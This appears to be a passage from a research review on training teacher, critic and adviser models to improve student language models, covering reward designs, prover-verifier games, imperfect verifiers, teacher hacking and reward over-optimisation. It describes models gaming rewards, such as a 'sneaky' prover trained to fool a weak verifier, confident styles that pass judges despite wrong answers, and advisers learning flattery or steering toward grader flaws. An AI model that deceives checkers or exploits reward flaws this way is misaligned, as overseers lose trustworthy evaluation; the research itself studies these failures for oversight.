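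Some of this gain may come from the second attempt alone, as it did in Cupiał and colleagues' tests. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and that aspect of the text improves. This matters less when training compares several critiques of the same draft, because on average they all benefit equally from the second attempt. The second attempt mainly makes the teacher look better in the final results than it is.

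### Explaining a solution to a student

A critic's reward depends on whether the student happens to succeed, so a hard problem may produce no successes to learn from. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoid this by giving the teacher the solution and measuring how likely the student finds it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The teacher reads a question and its solution, then writes an explanation that leads from one to the other.
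2. The student receives the question and the explanation, formatted as if it were the student's own reasoning. It writes nothing, but its probabilities show how plausible it finds each token of the solution.
3. The teacher's reward depends on these probabilities and on how naturally the explanation follows from the question alone.

With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the solution and $e$ for the explanation, the first part of the reward is

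$$r^{\text{SS}}=\operatorname{avg}_n\,\log\pi(y_n\mid x,e,y_{<n})+\alpha\,\min_n\,\log\pi(y_n\mid x,e,y_{<n})$$

where $\pi$ is again the student's distribution. By itself, this would reward a teacher for simply copying the solution into the explanation. The second part penalises explanations that the student couldn't have written without the solution:

$$r^{\text{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}_n D_n+\alpha\,\max_n D_n,\qquad D_n=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x,y,e_{<n})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,e_{<n})\bigr)$$

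Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution, and the total reward is $r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda r^{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda=3$ and $\alpha=0.01$.

Suppose one explanation of 17 × 24 works out 340 and 68 and adds them, and the student then gives 408 a probability of 0.90. Another just states that the answer is 408, and the probability is 0.99. Leaving out the small $\alpha$ terms, the first part of the reward is −0.11 for the working and −0.01 for the bare answer, so the bare answer scores higher. But if the average divergence is 0.1 nats for the working and 1.5 for the bare answer, the total reward is −0.41 for the working and −4.51 for the bare answer.

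The minimum and maximum terms reflect a single bad token even when it barely changes the average. Without them, the teacher could make up for one incomprehensible leap by padding the explanation with easy sentences. When Cetin and colleagues removed both terms, the explanations became repetitive and grew to almost twice the length of those in their comparison data.

This method moves the teacher towards the student, whereas self-distillation uses the same divergence, between a teacher with the solution and a student without it, to move the student towards the teacher. Training the teacher in this way should make it less likely to skip checks that a student would need. The explanations were 39 per cent longer than the comparison data and often included additional checks.

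The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned students on its explanations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned students on DeepSeek-R1's explanations of the same problems, after another model had edited those explanations. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

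| Student and number of examples | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's explanations | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion, 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion, 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion, 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

These students worked alone on new problems, so the gains are in unassisted accuracy. The gains are less certain than they look from the averages. AIME has 30 questions, which each student answered once, and with the full data, students trained on the two sources of explanations differ there by one question at either student size. The small teacher also relied on DeepSeek-R1, since it started by fine-tuning on R1's explanations and the student that supplied its reward had trained on them too. The experiment shows that a small teacher with the solutions can improve on a large model's explanations,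 but not that it could have done so without the large model.

Without the divergence penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, which the remaining reward favours. Students trained on its output averaged 34.1 per cent, five points below where they had started. A teacher can therefore make its student more confident of the right answer on every training problem and still leave it worse at solving new ones. With the penalty, the reward predicted students' accuracy well. Cetin and colleagues had a teacher write 16 explanations per problem, sorted them by reward into 16 sets and trained a student on each set. The sets' reward ranks correlated with the students' later accuracy at over 0.89.

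The teacher's skill also carried over to a new task, combining given numbers to reach a target. Although the teacher had not been trained on it, students trained on the teacher's explanations did better than a model trained on the task by reinforcement learning. The teacher still needed a correct solution to each problem.

### Tutoring a student over several turns

The easiest way to raise a student's score is to tell it the answer, so teachers trained this way need protection against leakage. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, build this protection into the reward, using an adjustable weight to balance the student's success against the quality of the teaching. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, instead block any message that reveals the final answer. Their teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, receives no solution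 but first solves the problem privately. After the conversation, the student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, attempts the problem several times with the conversation in its prompt. The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy on these attempts minus its accuracy without the conversation.

The students also differ in the help they accept. One accepts a plan with subgoals, another a comparison of two approaches, and a filter blocks messages of the wrong kind. The teacher has to work out the student's preference from its complaints. The students solved 36 per cent of the problems alone, 48.6 per cent with the untrained teacher and 69.0 per cent with the trained one. Some of this gain comes from learning to get messages past the filter. But training with varied students also improved the teacher's help for a student with no preference. That student solved 76.2 per cent of the problems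 with this teacher, and 63.1 per cent with a teacher trained only with students that had no preference.

All these scores measure assisted accuracy on the problem under discussion. The filter allows partial solutions, so a teacher can earn the reward by leaving only the last step to the student. However, 96 high school teachers compared the trained model's replies with the untrained model's and preferred the trained model's in 79.6 per cent of the judgements that weren't ties, which suggests that it does more than give away most of the solution. The teachers judged only single replies, and nobody measured whether a student learned anything from them.

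On a separate test of tutoring skills, training also raised the teacher's score for the quality of its replies from 52.5 to 79.2 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at locating a student's mistake from 37.1 to 30.3 per cent. Accuracy fell further, to 18.7 per cent, in the model trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method. A student can often succeed after a good general explanation, so the reward does little to train the teacher to identify the exact mistake.

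The teacher can also be the weaker model. In *WST* (2025), a weak teacher writes instructions for a stronger student and earns a positive reward only if the student beats its own unaided average. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter adviser raised a 7-billion-parameter student's translation score from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the student directly raised it to 42.4, so the adviser achieved about 70 per cent of that gain without changing the student. By contrast, *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) rewards the teacher for continuing a student's unfinished attempts to the right answer, regardless of whether the student improves. This trains the teacher to recover from a student's mistakes but not to explain them.

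### A strong adviser and a weak student

Most of this work aims at better students or better tutoring. An untested proposal on an AI safety forum uses the same reward to make a strong model helpful and honest. It involves a weak model A and a strong model B:

1. A drafts an answer to a request and sends it to B, or asks B questions about it.
2. B works on the problem too, then replies.
3. A writes a new answer.
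4. B earns a reward according to how much better the new answer is than the draft.

The proposal also includes a test for whether B has made the problem too easy. A still weaker model, C, attempts the task with only A's draft, and then with B's reply as well. If C succeeds only with B's reply, B has probably given away too much and should have given a hint.

According to the proposal, this arrangement rewards B for helping A and not for flattering it, which is largely right about direct flattery. Conventional training on human feedback rewards replies that the reader likes, so undeserved praise can earn a high score. Here, praise for a wrong draft is rewarded only if the next draft improves. But B's reply works only if A acts on it, so B also learns to be persuasive, and if A follows advice more readily after a compliment, B will learn to compliment A. The reward also can't distinguish a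 true reason from one that is only persuasive when both lead A to the same answer.

The proposal's author concedes that B may steer A towards flaws in the reward. If the grader gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, B can get more reward by advising A to agree. The flattery then appears in A's answer to the user instead of in B's reply to A. The author expects such steering to be easy to notice, because A would have to be willing to exploit the flaw or fail to understand that it was doing so. But B is stronger than A by design, so A may often fail to understand what is wrong with B's advice. A can also exploit many flaws without doing anything suspicious. For example, advice to sound more confident and add more detail looks harmless, but some graders will reward answers that follow it whether or not they are better.

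The test with C has a similar weakness. It would catch a reply that states the answer, since C could copy it. But C might also succeed because B explained a difficult idea unusually well, and the test would then penalise good teaching. The result also depends heavily on how weak C is, since a hint containing the whole solution would pass if A could follow it but C couldn't. The divergence penalty of Cetin and colleagues addresses the same problem without a third model, but it requires access to both models' probabilities.

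A commenter objected that the method resembles other proposals for scalable oversight but has a large drawback, since the stronger model would be used only to align the weaker one, which is the opposite of what a company wants. The author replied that the method trains B, and that A and C are only part of B's training environment. The commenter accepted this and thought the idea practical enough to test, preferably on a model fresh from pre-training rather than one that was already deceptive. The reply resolves the objection about an idle strong model, but training would still take a lot of compute, because every reward requires text from at least two models and the test requires repeated attempts by a third.

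Xie and colleagues tested the core of the proposal, the cycle of draft, critique and revision, with a critic no stronger than its student. Xu and colleagues tested a stronger teacher. Both groups found that the teacher became more useful, but neither measured whether it also became more honest, and neither included a counterpart to C.

### Training a strong model to be checked by a weak one

An earlier experiment at OpenAI provides more direct evidence on honesty. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model, called the verifier, could check. The verifier only has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

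The strong model, called the prover, plays two roles according to its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns from labelled solutions, including those from earlier rounds, to score correct ones higher. The prover then trains against this verifier. With $V'$ for the verifier's score minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem, the prover's reward is

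$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A helpful prover's solution fits its role if it is correct, and a sneaky prover's if it is incorrect. Under this rule, a helpful prover loses more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong one with a score of 0.5. Kirchner and colleagues chose the rule because a stricter one that put correctness first worked less well. They suspect that under the stricter rule the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors.

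Both models were from the GPT-4 family, and the tasks were grade-school mathematics problems. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. A prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions became so long and strange that the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover was more accurate than at the start, and its solutions were as easy to judge as before. Training the prover to write for a weak model therefore also made its solutions clearer to humans, even though no humans took part in the training.

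Over the rounds of the game, the sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Meanwhile, the verifier became harder to fool. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps after the first round. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses that soundness has to hold against every possible prover, so a few failed attacks can't guarantee it.

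In another experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the prover was right. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 per cent. After more rounds, larger verifiers resisted being misled, but a pilot, again flawed, gave no clear sign that the solutions became easier for humans to judge. A weak model's approval is therefore a poor reward for a strong model unless something else checks whether the answers are correct. The forum proposal does better here because it rewards B for A's next answer rather than for A's opinion of the advice.

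The solutions became clearer but less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracy as roughly 60 per cent after the game, compared with 80 per cent after training for correctness alone. They avoided this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions for the verifier while keeping the answer. With small models, the rewritten solutions were 56.9 per cent correct, almost the same as the originals, while a prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3 per cent. That gap may be exaggerated, since the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee ran no human tests, so it isn't known whether their solutions are easier for people to check.

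### Can a student's progress expose a dishonest teacher?

If a reliable verifier confirms that a student has improved, the teacher's reply led to more correct answers on that task. Training on this improvement makes some kinds of dishonesty less likely, because a teacher loses reward when it steers its student towards wrong answers. But the reward depends only on the student's answer, so two replies that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if one of them is false.

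Suppose the student has written that 17 × 4 is 58, and the teacher objects that no multiple of 17 is below 60. This is false, since 51 is a multiple of 17, but the student recalculates, gets 68 and reaches the correct final answer, 408. The teacher earns the full reward despite its false explanation. The student may repeat the false rule on another problem, but that would not reduce the teacher's reward.

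A student's progress also can't show whether its teacher is withholding something. Training compares the teacher's replies with one another, so if the teacher never mentions a much better method it knows, no reply gets a higher reward for revealing it. A lack of progress doesn't prove withholding either, because an honest teacher may have a student that can't use its advice.

Testing the student later, alone and on new problems, would catch more, including the teacher that copied out solutions and probably one whose false rules misled the student. But it measures the effect of what the teacher wrote, not whether the teacher believed it. Kirchner and colleagues come closer to testing honesty, because they check the strong model's own solution and train the verifier against deliberate deception. But they check only the final answer, not each step, and they need the correct answers to do it.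 They hope that a model trained to be clear where answers are known will stay clear where they aren't, but they didn't test this.

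## What happens when the teacher is wrong?

How much harm a teacher's errors do depends on which problems it gets wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose a student gets 800 of 1,000 problems right and its teacher would get 900 right. If the teacher's 100 errors are spread evenly, it is right on about 180 of the 200 problems the student gets wrong. If all 100 errors are among those 200, it is right on only half of the problems where the student needs help.

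Even a teacher that can solve all 200 may make mistakes when it has to continue the student's attempt. The teacher in the multiplication example could work out 17 × 24, but after the student's "340 + 58 =" it favoured 398. Assuming that the teacher is correct can therefore mean assuming that it is correct on average, on the tasks the student fails, or after the student has made a mistake. A benchmark score supports only the first assumption. A teacher that supplies labels has to be correct on the tasks the student fails, and one that supplies token probabilities or replies also has to be correct after the student has made a mistake.

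Song and Zheng trace the last requirement to earlier work on imitation learning. If a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's own path, its total loss over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $\varepsilon T^2$, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. Asking the expert for guidance at the points the learner reaches reduces this growth, but only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. On-policy distillation depends on the same condition. Robert and Qader cite an estimate that only about half of a teacher's token-level corrections help, which suggests that teachers often fail to meet this condition.

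### Why random errors do less damage

Suppose a teacher mislabels 30 per cent of a large set of multiplication problems, making a different mistake each time. The mistakes follow no pattern that applies to new problems, so correct multiplication remains the best way to predict the labels. If the teacher instead drops the carry in every product of a certain kind, the error follows a rule that the student can learn.

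For a right-or-wrong reward, the effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the probability that the teacher passes a wrong answer and $b$ the probability that it fails a right one. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the expected gap between them is

$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b$$

With $a=b=0.1$, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, a gap of 0.8. With $a=b=0.5$, both earn 0.5, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. If $a+b$ exceeds 1, wrong answers earn more than right ones. The gap can be zero even when the teacher's accuracy is high. A teacher that passes every answer has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the student learns nothing from the reward. If the student is right 90 per cent of the time, that teacher is still 90 per cent accurate.

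Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier, but is only $1-a-b$ times as large. This holds if the errors depend only on whether the answer is right.

The student therefore needs more attempts to learn the same thing. If half its attempts are right and $a=b$, the number it needs to detect the difference as clearly as with an error-free teacher grows roughly as $1/(1-a-b)^2$. It needs about 1.6 times as many attempts when both error rates are 0.1, and 25 times as many when both are 0.4.

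Errors that depend on an answer's style are more dangerous, because they can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a student's attempts at 17 × 24 have these chances of passing:

| Attempt | Chance that the teacher passes it |
|---|---|
| 408, with one line of working | 0.80 |
| 398, with one line of working | 0.10 |
| 398, with a long and confident explanation | 0.95 |

A wrong attempt now gets the highest reward. A test before training might not reveal the problem. If one wrong answer in twenty has the confident style, the average value of $a$ is only 0.14, and the gap is large, at 0.66. But as training makes the confident style more common, $a$ rises towards 0.95 and the gap falls to −0.15. A confident explanation that reaches 408 might also pass 95 per cent of the time, but the student would then get no extra reward for being right. On a problem the student can't solve, the confident style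 is its only way to get a high reward.

Cai and colleagues express this as an extra term in the update. Let $r$ be the teacher's mark, $G$ the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more probable, and $c$ whether the attempt is correct. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[rG\mid c]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid c]+\operatorname{Cov}(r,G\mid c)$$

The covariance is zero if the teacher's errors are random among right answers and among wrong ones. If the teacher favours a style, the covariance pushes the student towards that style whether or not the answers are right, and collecting more attempts doesn't remove this effect. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models acting as judges accepted 35 to 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

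### Training on the verdicts of imperfect verifiers

Cai and colleagues examined 500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math 7B to see what errors real verifiers make. A program that compared final answers rejected 52 right ones and accepted no wrong ones. In one case it rejected the decimal 0.028672 when the reference answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A language model used as a judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one whose final answer was an empty box.

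The judge's errors remove almost all the signal. These counts put $a+b$ at 0.96 or more, however many of the 500 answers were right. (The sum is smallest if 205 were right, which gives $a=0.57$ and $b=0.40$.) Right answers therefore earned at most 0.04 more than wrong ones on average.

Cai and colleagues also trained four small models with different sources of reward. In the version with appeals, the program first marked every answer, and a language model then rechecked a random sample of the answers the program had rejected. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt across six mathematics tests.

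| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 25.2 | 45.2 | 12.6 |
| Program | 31.6 | 41.1 | 50.8 | 15.9 |
| Language model | 27.0 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 8.7 |
| Program with appeals | 30.1 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 14.1 |
| Program with appeals and a correction for $b$ | 33.7 | 43.1 | 53.2 | 17.3 |

All four models did worse with the language model's verdicts than with the program's, and Llama ended with a lower score than it started with. The Qwen models still improved, but their scores can rise even with random rewards, so their improvement is weak evidence that the language model is a good judge.

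In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues made the simulated verifier's errors depend on the format of the answer. It passed 20 per cent of wrong answers. It failed 5 per cent of right answers in the usual format, but 45 per cent of those in riskier formats such as decimals. The smallest Qwen model fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. The formula alone would not predict this fall, because the gap was 0.75 in the usual format and 0.35 in the others, so right answers earned more on average in every format.

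Noisy rewards also did broader damage. After noisy training, Llama scored 43.9 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. It scored 73.9 per cent both before training and after training with clean rewards. The formula describes the average of very many updates, but a real run makes a limited number, and their errors can add up.

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, one remedy is to adjust the rewards:

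$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a=b=0.1$, the reward for a pass becomes 1.125 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.125. Right answers then earn exactly 1 on average and wrong ones 0. A second version, in the last row of the table, needs only an estimate of $b$. In the experiment with format-dependent errors, the two corrections raised the smallest Qwen model to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent, although both assume constant error rates.

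These gains are hard to interpret. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, which cancels any such adjustment, so Cai and colleagues left out the standardisation in the corrected versions. Some of the improvement may come from leaving it out and not from the estimates of $a$ and $b$.

### Teacher hacking

A student that copies its teacher's probabilities has no reward to exploit, but it can still learn the teacher's flaws. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. They define it as training in which the student's distance from the teacher shrinks while its distance from the truth grows. Measuring the second distance requires access to the truth, so they let an oracle model define it:

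1. The oracle, Flan-T5-XL, has 3 billion parameters. It writes summaries of 25,000 texts, and both the teacher and the student fine-tune on them.
2. The teacher, with 800 million parameters, writes summaries of 200,000 texts. The student, with 250 million, learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on these summaries in 50 passes through the data.
3. During training, the researchers measure the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on texts outside the training set.

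At first the student got closer to both models. With more passes it kept getting closer to the teacher but moved away from the oracle. Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which a student matches its teacher better on the training data but worse on new data. Here the student was still becoming more like its teacher on new texts. The same thing happened on translation and instruction-following tasks and with other measures of divergence.

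Training on fresh data prevented this problem. When the teacher wrote new summaries for every batch, or the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities, the student moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle throughout training. When only a tenth of the batches contained fresh text from the student, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and when half of them did, the problem disappeared. Limiting training to between one and three passes over the data also prevented it.

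Variety mattered as well. When Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of summaries constant but used a half or a fifth as many texts, with two or five summaries of each, the student ended up further from the oracle. Keeping all the texts and adding a second or third summary of each brought it closer. Variety made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because the sentences were already short and similar.

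In practice there is no oracle, so a developer needs a way to detect teacher hacking using only the teacher. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher followed a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With fixed data, teacher hacking began at about the point where the distance departed from this line, and Tiapkin and colleagues propose using such a departure to detect it.

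Their experiment on variety shows a weakness in this test. The student's distance from the oracle differed between varied and repetitive data, but its distance from the teacher was almost the same, so a developer who measured only the distance from the teacher would have missed the difference. The departure from the line also may not distinguish teacher hacking from overfitting. When the student had only 77 million parameters and the teacher 800 million, the student's distance from the teacher rose slightly on new texts, which Tiapkin and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The remedies for the two problems are much the same, so a developer may not need to tell them apart.

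Fresh data also doesn't correct the teacher's errors. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is. If the student starts closer to the truth than its teacher, as a strong student of a weak teacher may, imitating the teacher well makes it worse. The experiments show how to avoid additional damage from a fixed set of examples, but they used models much smaller than those that developers distil today.

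### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Tiapkin and colleagues based their design on the gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used in 2022 to study a similar effect. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and choosing the one with the highest proxy score.

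In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, the gold score for the best of $n$ answers followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to a choice among about 150 answers. Choosing among more answers would then make the result worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

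Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping earlier. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more.

Their analysis also supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. An answer with proxy score $\hat x$ then has an expected gold score of

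$$\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variances are equal, half of any increase in the proxy score is real. Noise of this kind wastes effort, but it can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Since the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that the proxy has other flaws.

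Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model directly on preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

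Aouad and colleagues worked out how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the optimised model may diverge from the original by at most $K$, the best attainable improvement in the gold score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

Allowing much more divergence than $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons help only slowly, since increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

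The pattern persisted when random noise reversed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The noise was fairly benign because it reversed labels most often when the two answers had similar gold scores, where a mistake does little harm. Labels that consistently favoured one style would be a harder test.

### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable safeguard is a verifier that decides the reward independently of the teacher. In the conversational methods of DeepMind and SocraticPO, a student misled into a wrong answer gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce the mistake. Distillation from token probabilities lacks this protection, because each correction changes the student whether or not the attempt succeeds. A developer can add a verifier to select which attempts to keep corrections from, but an attempt can reach the correct answer even if some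 of the corrections were wrong. A verifier also works only for tasks with checkable answers.

A second judge can make the verdicts worse. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, appeals to a language model were meant to restore right answers that the program had wrongly rejected. Without the additional correction, the appeals lowered the average score of three of the four models, probably because the language model also accepted some wrong answers that the program had rightly rejected. The appeals would then have raised $a$ while lowering $b$.

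Using several teachers can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each have $a=b=0.1$ and err independently. A majority vote lowers both error rates to 0.028 and widens the gap from 0.8 to 0.94. Requiring all three to pass an answer lowers $a$ to 0.001 but raises $b$ to 0.27, which narrows the gap to 0.73. Requiring all three may still be better if the student is likely to search for wrong answers that pass. But if all three teachers are fooled by the same confident style, voting won't catch those errors, and teachers trained on similar data are likely to share such weaknesses.

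Ensembles of reward models, which average several models' scores or use the lowest, have the same limit. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though according to the title of one study they "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. When teachers specialise in different subjects, it is difficult to choose which one to follow. Song and Zheng add that agreement between the teacher's and the student's predictions doesn't show that the teacher is right, although some methods use it to decide which corrections to trust.

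A teacher could also abstain when it is unsure. If it makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts, and 80 of them are among the 200 verdicts it is least sure of, leaving out those 200 reduces the error rate from 10 to 2.5 per cent. The training algorithm has to ignore the attempts on which the teacher abstains, since giving them a reward of zero would treat right answers among them as failures. Abstention works only if the teacher tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It doesn't catch wrong answers that the teacher confidently accepts, and it tends to remove the hardest problems, where the student most needs supervision. Filtering a weak teacher's labels by confidence has the same drawback.

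All these remedies depend on knowing when the teacher errs, and the student's own work is the most informative place to look. A developer can collect the student's failed attempts at problems with known answers, cut each one off just after its first mistake, and check whether the teacher's correction or reply leads back to the right answer. Unlike a benchmark of complete problems, this tests the teacher on the kind of text it will have to supervise. If the teacher gives scores, the developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each format and style.

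Cai and colleagues estimate $b$ during training by sending a random tenth of the rejected answers to the second judge. They assume that the program accepts hardly any wrong answers, which was true of the 500 they examined. If the main judge were a language model, the accepted answers would need checking too, because training reinforces them. The checks also have to continue throughout training, because a style rare in one sample can be common in the next.

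## Can a correct teacher still teach the wrong thing?

A teacher could pass every such check, never make a factual mistake, and still make its student less truthful. Training on correct answers affects what the student believes, when it answers, how it writes, and sometimes preferences that appear nowhere in the training text.

### When the teacher knows more than the student

In a talk on truthfulness summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that correct answers can teach a model to make things up. He treats a pre-trained model as a store of facts, and fine-tuning as a way of teaching it what to do with them. If a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the model has stored that fact, it learns to report stored facts. If another asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has never encountered *Solo*, the correct answer teaches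 it to name a film whether or not it has stored the title. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, meaning that they would state more invented facts as true.

Conversely, a teacher that says "I don't know" to a question the student could have answered trains the student to withhold what it knows. An Alignment Forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, describes both errors in models that imitate people. A model that knows less than the person rarely asks questions, because the person rarely needed to. It guesses the missing facts and acts as confidently as the person did. A model that knows more than the person asks for information it doesn't need and then ignores it. The post treats overconfidence as the more dangerous error because nothing alerts the user that the model is guessing.

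Suppose a user asks where Ada Brandt, an invented botanist, went to university. The teacher knows she went to Uppsala and says so. The student has never read about Brandt, and nothing in her name suggests Uppsala. But it can learn from many such exchanges that a question like this is followed by the name of a university. Suppose the student gets 1,000 of these questions, knows the answer to 600, and would guess 5 per cent of the rest correctly.

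| What the student has learned to do | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question, like a teacher that knows everything | 620 | 380 | 0 |
| Answer only what it knows | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Copy a teacher that knows half of what the student knows | 300 | 0 | 700 |

The last row assumes that the student can't predict which half the teacher knows, so it declines to answer about half of the questions it could have got right.

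During the conversation, the teacher's reply does no harm, because "Uppsala" is then in the prompt and the student can repeat it. The problem arises when a developer trains the student to give the same answer without the reply, as self-distillation does at every token. A teacher with Brandt's biography in its prompt might give "Uppsala" a probability of 0.95 and the opening words of "I'm not sure" a probability of 0.01, while the student gives them 0.02 and 0.40. The correction is accurate, but it trains the student not to admit ignorance, much as an informed teacher can discourage checking. The student might at least have worked out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't work out where Brandt studied by reasoning.

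### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its mistakes about things it had known before increased roughly in proportion to the number it learned. Stopping training early helped, as did removing the unknown facts.

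In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, where the answer to any question unfamiliar to the model was always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions drifted towards an even split between B and C. With trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know", and the model then said this more often the less familiar a new question was. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions at random, the model used the phrase just as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones. The student therefore has to see admissions of ignorance on the questions it can't answer itself, and what the teacher knows is a poor guide to which questions those are.

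Later work confirms the damage but revises the explanation. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a model about some of these people through further pre-training, then fine-tuned it on questions. When every question about one attribute concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it already knew fell by more than half. A few unknown people did little harm among many known ones, but even a small set of unknown people could do a lot of harm if the model saw no known examples of that attribute. The proportion of new facts in the whole dataset therefore matters less than whether a whole type of fact is new. Adding a small amount of known material late in training repaired much of the damage.

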